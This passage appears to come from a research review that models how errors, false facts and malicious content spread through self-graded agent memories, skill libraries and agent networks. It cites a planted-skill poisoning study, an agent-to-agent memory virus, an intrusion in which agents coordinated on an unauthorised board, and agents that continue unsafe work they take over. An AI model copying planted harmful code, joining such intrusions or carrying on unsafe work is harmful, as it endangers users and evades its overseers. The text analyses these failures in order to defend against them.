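If $q(p)$ is greater than $p$, the new entries are worse than the memory as a whole, so $p$ rises. If it is smaller, $p$ falls. The memory settles at a fixed point, where $p = q(p)$. Inserting the formula for $e$ and multiplying out gives

$$\kappa(s-\ell)\,p^2 - \big(s - e_0(s-\ell) - \kappa\ell\big)\,p + e_0\ell = 0$$

Suppose that the agent gets 30% of tasks wrong with a clean memory, accepts 40% of its wrong answers and accepts 90% of its right ones. Without feedback ($\kappa=0$), the wrong share is $0.12/(0.12+0.63) = 16\%$. With $\kappa=0.38$, the equation becomes $0.19p^2 - 0.598p + 0.12 = 0$, and the wrong share settles at about 21.5%. Other values of $\kappa$ give the following results for a memory that starts out clean:

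| Feedback $\kappa$ | Wrong share of trusted memory | Error rate on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.0% | 30.0% |
| 0.20 | 18.4% | 33.7% |
| 0.38 | 21.5% | 38.2% |
| 0.60 | 28.2% | 46.9% |
| 0.75 | 40.0% | 60.0% |
| 0.80 | 100% | 100% |

The jump in the last row occurs because the lower fixed point has disappeared. At $\kappa=0.75$ there are three fixed points, at 40%, 80% and 100%. A memory that starts less than 80% wrong moves to 40%, while one that starts above 80% becomes entirely wrong. As $\kappa$ increases, the points at 40% and 80% move towards each other and meet at about 55% when $\kappa$ is near 0.79. With any stronger feedback, even a clean memory ends up entirely wrong.

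### Grading errors on real tasks

The example's 40% acceptance rate for wrong answers is realistic. On factual questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 31% of its own wrong answers, GPT-5.4-mini 54% and the full GPT-5.4 model 41%.

Asadolahi and colleagues measured all four quantities on BIRD, a benchmark of 1,534 questions that an agent answers by writing database queries. Their agent retrieved the four most similar past episodes, along with their grades. It accepted 76% of its wrong queries and 90% of its right ones. Its error rate was 32% when it retrieved no trusted episodes that were wrong, and rose with the share of retrieved episodes that were both trusted and wrong, giving $\kappa \approx 0.38$. With these values, the formula predicts that 45% of trusted episodes will be wrong, compared with 28% if feedback is left out. The actual share was 42%.

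This match is weaker evidence of feedback than it looks, because the acceptance rates and the agent's overall error rate of 46% already imply a wrong share of 42%, whatever caused the errors. The case for feedback depends on the agent's error rate being only 32% with a clean memory, but that figure comes from questions for which it happened to retrieve clean episodes, and those questions may have been easier. The link between wrong memories and errors did hold within each of the benchmark's three difficulty levels, which makes it less likely that easier questions explain the lower error rate.

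An experiment that changed only the stored grades gives more direct evidence. The researchers' method, LUCID, withdraws the good grade from an episode if its query crashes, gives different results when repeated, returns nothing where the question expects an answer, or searches for a name that isn't in the question. None of these checks needs the right answer. Averaged over two runs with the questions in different orders, the results were:

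| Agent | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No memory | 52.4% |
| Memory with the agent's own grades | 54.0% |
| Memory with grades corrected by LUCID | 56.9% |

LUCID beat the self-graded memory by 1.9 points in one run and 3.9 in the other, and both 95% confidence intervals excluded zero, so wrong grades reduced accuracy. But the self-graded memory was still slightly better than no memory, with more than two fifths of its trusted episodes wrong.

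The loop on BIRD was also far from collapse. At the measured acceptance rates, $\kappa$ would have to reach 0.68 for the memory to become entirely wrong. When the researchers recalculated $\kappa$ for eight retrieved episodes instead of four, it rose to 0.44.

### A second opinion has to make different mistakes

An obvious remedy is to have another model check the grades. Let $b$ be the error in a stored grade and $\nu$ the checker's error on the same episode. Moving the grade a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the checker's score leaves an error of

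$$b' = (1-\alpha)b + \alpha\nu$$

The checker's error can be split into a part that follows the original one and an unrelated part, $\nu = \beta b + \eta$. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(b') = \big(1-\alpha(1-\beta)\big)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(b) + \alpha^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\eta)$$

If $\beta$ is 1 or more, the checker repeats the agent's mistakes in full, and no choice of $\alpha$ makes the grades more accurate. When the variance of $\eta$ is a quarter of the variance of $b$, a checker with $\beta=0$ can remove 80% of the error variance, and one with $\beta=0.5$ can remove 50%. A checker that shares some of the agent's errors therefore still helps, so the formula supports a weaker claim than that of Asadolahi and colleagues, who call independence a necessary condition for correction.

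In practice, checkers that relied only on a model's own knowledge did poorly. On 300 stored answers from Haiku 4.5, the full GPT-5.4 model's errors had a correlation of 0.31 with the original grading errors. Using it to correct the grades raised their correlation with the truth only from 0.22 to 0.32. A checker that looked up outside evidence made errors that were nearly independent of the original ones (a correlation of 0.05), and it raised the grades' correlation with the truth to 0.81. Voting among three GPT-5.4 models of different sizes didn't help much. When all three agreed, they were right only 21% of the time.

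A checker can help even if it misses some wrong episodes. If correcting a wrong grade gains $g$ on average and spoiling a right one loses $h$, flagging episodes helps as long as more than $h/(g+h)$ of the flagged ones are wrong. LUCID missed many wrong episodes, but 90% of the episodes it flagged were wrong, compared with 46% of all episodes.

### A memory that never deletes

The first model describes an average, so it can hide large differences between individual agents. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the same loop many times with a memory that only grows. Each run concerned one fact, such as a figure for an invented company, and began with ten records, either one or nine of which gave a false value. At each of 150 steps, the agent retrieved eight records at random, answered a question about the fact and added its answer to the memory.

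The central quantity is the copy function $\gamma(\varphi)$, the probability that the agent gives a false answer when a share $\varphi$ of the retrieved records is false. Let $f$ be the false share of a store with $n$ records, and let $G(f)$ be the average of $\gamma(\varphi)$ over all the samples the agent might draw. One new record then changes $f$ on average by

$$\frac{G(f)-f}{n+1}$$

The share of false records in the store tends to move toward their share among the records the agent is writing. Each new record has less effect than the one before, because $n$ keeps growing.

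When nine of the ten starting records were false, most runs ended near one of two extremes. Five models were run 44 times each, and in 173 of the 220 runs more than half of the final records were false. Only 3.6% of runs ended with between about 31% and 51% of records false, compared with 20.6% if outcomes had been evenly spread. The worst possible result was 159 false records out of 160, because the one true starting record could never be removed.

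Two runs of Gemma 3 27B ended very differently after a small initial difference. In both, seven of the first eight retrieved records were false. In one run, the model still gave the true value at the first step, gave it in 148 of 150 answers, and ended with a store that was 7% false. In the other, it copied the false value at the first step, never gave the true one, and ended with a store that was 99.4% false.

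The runs split this way because models copy a falsehood more readily when they retrieve more copies of it, so early answers reinforce themselves. When the researchers replaced the model with a coin that ignored the records and gave a false answer 30% of the time, 113 of 300 runs ended in the nearly empty middle. Simulating the loop from each model's measured copy function also came close to the real results, provided they measured the function on enough topics. The table shows the share of runs that ended mostly false:

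| Model | Observed | Simulated, copying measured on 3 topics | Simulated, copying measured on 44 topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.2% | 8.5% | 61.4% |
| Phi-4 | 72.7% | 39.8% | 80.7% |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 70.5% | 52.2% | 79.5% |
| Ministral 8B | 81.8% | 55.3% | 83.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

These are small models, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended mostly false in all 20 of its runs.

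### When a single false record can spread

In a nearly clean store, $f$ is small and the agent will rarely retrieve more than one false record. If it retrieves $k$ records, the chance of drawing a false one is about $kf$, and it then copies that record with probability $\gamma(1/k)$. So

$$G(f) \approx k f\,\gamma(1/k)$$

This is greater than $f$ exactly when $\gamma(1/k) > 1/k$. With eight retrieved records, false records tend to spread if the model copies a lone false one more than one time in eight.

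Chen and colleagues tested this threshold on 36 real facts about capital cities, and it correctly predicted whether the false share would rise or fall in 353 of 360 runs. Knowing the facts gave the models some protection. When every retrieved record was false, models copied the falsehood 100% of the time for invented facts, 71% for the real facts they knew least well, and 41% for those they knew best.

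The threshold gives only the direction of change from a fairly clean start. It doesn't locate the boundary between the two extremes, and the averaged equation also fails to do so. For four of the five models, the equation implies that a store with 90% false records should slowly improve, but most of their runs ended with mostly false records. Chen and colleagues also tried to derive the spread of outcomes. They expected it to shrink by a factor of 2.83 when the store started with eight times as many records, but it shrank by a factor of only 1.07. They conclude that successive answers are linked in a way their equation leaves out.

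### Why early correction beats late correction

Adding a verified true record to a store of $n$ records changes the false share from $f$ to $f\,n/(n+1)$. Adding fifteen at the start, when the store grows from 10 records to 25, multiplies the false share by $10/25 = 0.4$. Adding fifteen at the end, when it grows from 145 to 160, multiplies the share by only $145/160 \approx 0.91$. Early corrections also reach the agent before it has copied the falsehood many times.

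The experimental results were consistent with this. Within each row below, every schedule used the same number of verified records. Each figure is the percentage of 15 runs that ended mostly false. With no verified records, 47% of runs ended mostly false.

| Verified records | At the start | Evenly spaced | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 27% | 40% |
| 15 | 20% | 33% | 40% |
| 45 | 7% | 20% | 47% |

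There were so few runs that a single one changes a figure by almost seven points, but the three schedules ranked in the same order in a later experiment with 220 runs each. So a reviewer with limited time should check a new memory early and often, even though an old memory contains more to check.

Two other remedies had serious limits. When the stores began with a false majority, a gate that admitted only answers that agreed with the majority left every model's store about 99% false, because it rejected the corrections. Marking records with their source made no difference unless the marks correlated with the truth.

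All these results depend on random retrieval, whereas most real memories rank entries by similarity to the request. When Chen and colleagues switched to similarity ranking, the share of runs that ended mostly false fell from 53% to 3% if the store began with one false record in ten, but rose from 93% to 100% if it began with nine in ten. Ranking returned the same eight records at every step, so the store stayed close to its initial mix of true and false records. This helps keep a carefully filled memory accurate, but makes an already bad one even harder to correct.

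### Memories that can replace an entry

In a system that overwrites entries, by contrast, a false record can disappear. *RoMeRL* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) models a memory with a fixed number of slots. It focuses on useless entries that get good scores because the agent happened to retrieve them alongside useful ones.

Let $w_t$ be the share of slots with such an error after step $t$. Suppose a good slot turns bad with probability $u$ at each step, and a bad one turns good with probability $v$. Then

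$$w_{t+1} = (1-v)\,w_t + u\,(1-w_t)$$

and the share settles at

$$w^* = \frac{u}{u+v}$$

If 2% of good slots turn bad at each step ($u = 0.02$) and 8% of bad ones recover ($v = 0.08$), the share of bad slots in memory approaches 20%, whatever it was at the start. Yang and colleagues prove that this long-run share, $u/(u+v)$, is an upper limit when $u$ is the highest possible contamination rate and $v$ is the lowest possible recovery rate.

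Their own system keeps four slots per task, two for long-standing and recent evidence of success and two for long-standing and recent evidence of failure. It averaged 0.753 on three benchmarks, 2.9 points above the best comparable system, with a memory 84% smaller. These results show that a small memory can work well, but they don't test the formula, because that would require measuring $u$ and $v$.

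The formula guarantees a single outcome only because $u$ and $v$ don't depend on how bad the memory already is. In a self-graded memory, wrong entries cause new wrong entries, so $u$ rises with $w$. Several outcomes are then possible again, even if the system can overwrite entries.

### Skills that give rise to more skills

Skills can multiply too, as when one faulty Git skill led an agent to write two more. In *EVOMAL*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) model this as a branching process, which is also used to study whether a family line dies out. They planted malicious skills in the libraries of coding agents that write new skills by imitating old ones. An agent could copy a planted skill's harmful code into a new skill after only reading it, without running it. Across six models, this happened on 20% to 42% of tasks.

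An infected skill gives rise to an average of

$$\rho = c\,q\,\phi$$

new ones per round. Here $q$ is how often agents retrieve it, $c$ is the chance that an agent copies the harmful part after retrieving it, and $\phi$ is the share of new skills that stay in the library. If agents retrieve a skill three times per round, copy it 60% of the time and keep half of the copies, then $\rho=0.9$ and the infection dies out. With four retrievals, $\rho=1.2$ and it can grow.

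Wu and colleagues tested this by removing the planted skills after the first round and letting the agents continue for five more. By the end, Qwen3 was producing infected skills on 68% of tasks, all of them descended from the agent's own copies. Gemma 4 was at 29%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax had immediately returned to their no-attack baselines. DeepSeek had copied more readily than Gemma (67% against 60%), but its skills were so specific that the agent didn't retrieve them for later tasks.

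The formula wrongly predicted continued growth for DeepSeek because the researchers had measured $q$ for infected skills in isolation, whereas in a full library the copies competed for retrieval. A branching process treats family lines as independent, so it can't represent this competition.

The formula is still useful for choosing defences, because setting any one factor to zero ends the spread. Wu and colleagues' first defence, an instruction not to reproduce suspicious passages, reduces $c$. Their second keeps every new skill out of retrieval until a curator has signed it, which reduces $q$ to almost zero whatever the model does. This defence depends on the curator recognising bad skills, which scanners and reviewers often fail to do.

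### Epidemics among agents

Models of groups of agents borrow more directly from epidemiology. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, follow one false claim through a network. At any moment an agent has not met the claim, has received it, is passing it on, or has rejected it and still has the correction available. In the simplest case, one agent that passes on the claim creates an average of

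$$R = a\,\tau\,d$$

others. Here $d$ is the number of agents it can talk to, $\tau$ is the average number of times it exposes each of them before being corrected, and $a$ is the chance that an exposed agent adopts the claim. Below 1 the claim dies out, and above 1 it can spread.

More connections help agents compare independent answers but also give errors more ways to spread. Suppose each agent is right 65% of the time on its own and takes a majority vote with its neighbours. It needs 16 neighbours to be right 90% of the time. With 16 neighbours and $\tau=0.12$, a claim starts to spread if agents adopt it more than 52% of the time. Above that adoption rate, a network of this kind can't reach 90% accuracy without also letting the claim spread. This trade-off assumes that each new link adds messages. If every agent has a fixed number of messages to divide among its neighbours, extra links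 don't change $R$.

Niu and colleagues also tested six instances of Grok 4.3 on 36 invented questions. The average number of neighbours that immediately adopted a false claim rose from 0.67 with two connections to 1.67 with five, while the share of exposed neighbours that adopted it stayed at a third. But the experiment showed the agents a number for each source's reliability, and they followed those numbers in all 420 decisions. The test therefore confirmed the arithmetic and did not measure how easily an agent believes another agent. The agents also had no long-term memory.

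An average like $R$ can also hide large differences between agents. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), which measured an attack that spreads between agents' memories, reports that a few agents cause most of the spread. With such uneven spread, most chains of infection will stop early even if $R$ is above 1, while a few grow very large. The measured reproduction number fell below 1 later in the paper's experiment as the attack ran out of uninfected agents.

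*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues at Tencent, 2026) applies the same ideas to unsafe behaviour that begins by accident. The researchers were responding to an intrusion into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during which OpenAI agents exchanged information on an unauthorised message board. An investigation by METR and Redwood found roughly 1,200 participants and more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and about 700 agents took part in the attack. The incident comes closer to a large cascade than the campaigns described earlier, but the evidence from it doesn't show how the agents converged on the board. They may have found it independently or through something in their shared inputs.

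In a laboratory test with 20 scenarios, Wu and colleagues compared agents that started afresh with agents that took over unsafe work in progress. The four models did harm in 0% to 5% of tasks when they started afresh, but in 40% to 95% when they took over unsafe work. An agent that almost never starts harmful work may therefore continue harmful work that is already under way. The researchers say they did not demonstrate a cascade that spreads by itself, since they supplied the unsafe work themselves.

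### Two stores that feed each other

Most of these models track one kind of contamination in one kind of store or population. An agent with both notes and skills has two stores, and each can recontaminate the other. The following example, which is not a published result, uses invented numbers to show what a model of both stores would add.

Let $x_t$ and $y_t$ be the amounts of contamination in memory and in skills after round $t$. In each round, memory keeps half of its own contamination and receives 0.4 of the skills' contamination, for example when the agent records the results of a bad procedure. Skills keep 0.3 of their own and receive 0.6 of memory's, because the agent writes new procedures from its notes:

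$$x_{t+1} = 0.5\,x_t + 0.4\,y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = 0.6\,x_t + 0.3\,y_t$$

In the long run, both amounts change by the same factor each round. For a system that keeps shares $a$ and $d$ and passes on shares $b$ and $c$, this growth factor is

$$\lambda = \frac{a+d+\sqrt{(a-d)^2+4bc}}{2}$$

Here that is $(0.8+1)/2 = 0.9$, so contamination shrinks by 10% per round. If the flow from skills back to memory rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the factor becomes about 1.01 and contamination grows. Each store would still clean itself quickly if it were alone. Starting with 100 units in memory and none in skills, the totals are:

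| Round | Memory alone | Both stores, return flow 0.4 | Both stores, return flow 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 110 | 110 |
| 5 | 3 | 71 | 112 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 42 | 117 |
| 20 | 0.0 | 15 | 127 |
| 50 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 162 |

A one-round test could not distinguish the two joint systems. A test of memory alone would suggest that the problem disappears within ten rounds.

Tools add fresh contamination from outside. If one new unit enters memory every round, memory alone would settle at 2 units. With a return flow of 0.4, the system settles at about 6.4 units in memory and 5.5 in skills. At 0.55 the levels are 35 and 30, so an agent can become badly contaminated while the growth factor is still below the threshold of 1. At 0.6 there is no steady level.

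The example also shows why cleaning one store may achieve little. If memory and skills each hold 100 units and the operator empties memory, 40 units flow back from the skills in the next round.

If each store would clean itself when alone, the joint system grows exactly when

$$bc > (1-a)(1-d)$$

so an operator can prevent growth by reducing either flow. With the other numbers unchanged, the return flow has to stay below about 0.58. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* derives the same condition for two classes of agents that infect each other. It also uses invented values, and finds a growth factor of 1.092 although each class alone would be below 1. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) uses a similar linear model for any number of agents that adopt one another's unsupported claims.

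### What a joint model would need

As of early December 2026, no published model seemed to combine tools, memory and skills in a single agent. The equations are easy to write, as the two-store example shows, but the values to put into them are missing. Existing measurements of single links come from different agents and attacks. None seems to cover the flow from skills back to memory, which determined the outcome in the example.

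The shares are also unlikely to stay fixed. Repetition makes models more likely to copy a falsehood, so the shares can rise with contamination, while crowding in a skill library lowers them. A linear model is therefore a reasonable guide only while contamination is rare. A fuller model would also have to include the agent's effect on its own tools, for instance when an agent writes a false figure to a shared document and a week later reads it back as an outside source.

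One experiment could supply most of the missing numbers. Researchers would give a single agent a false statement through a tool, let it work for many sessions, and record which entries and skills were in the context each time it wrote a new entry or skill. The number of contaminated entries in each store after each session would give the flows between the stores. The researchers could then check whether the growth factor calculated from the first ten sessions predicts the next fifty.
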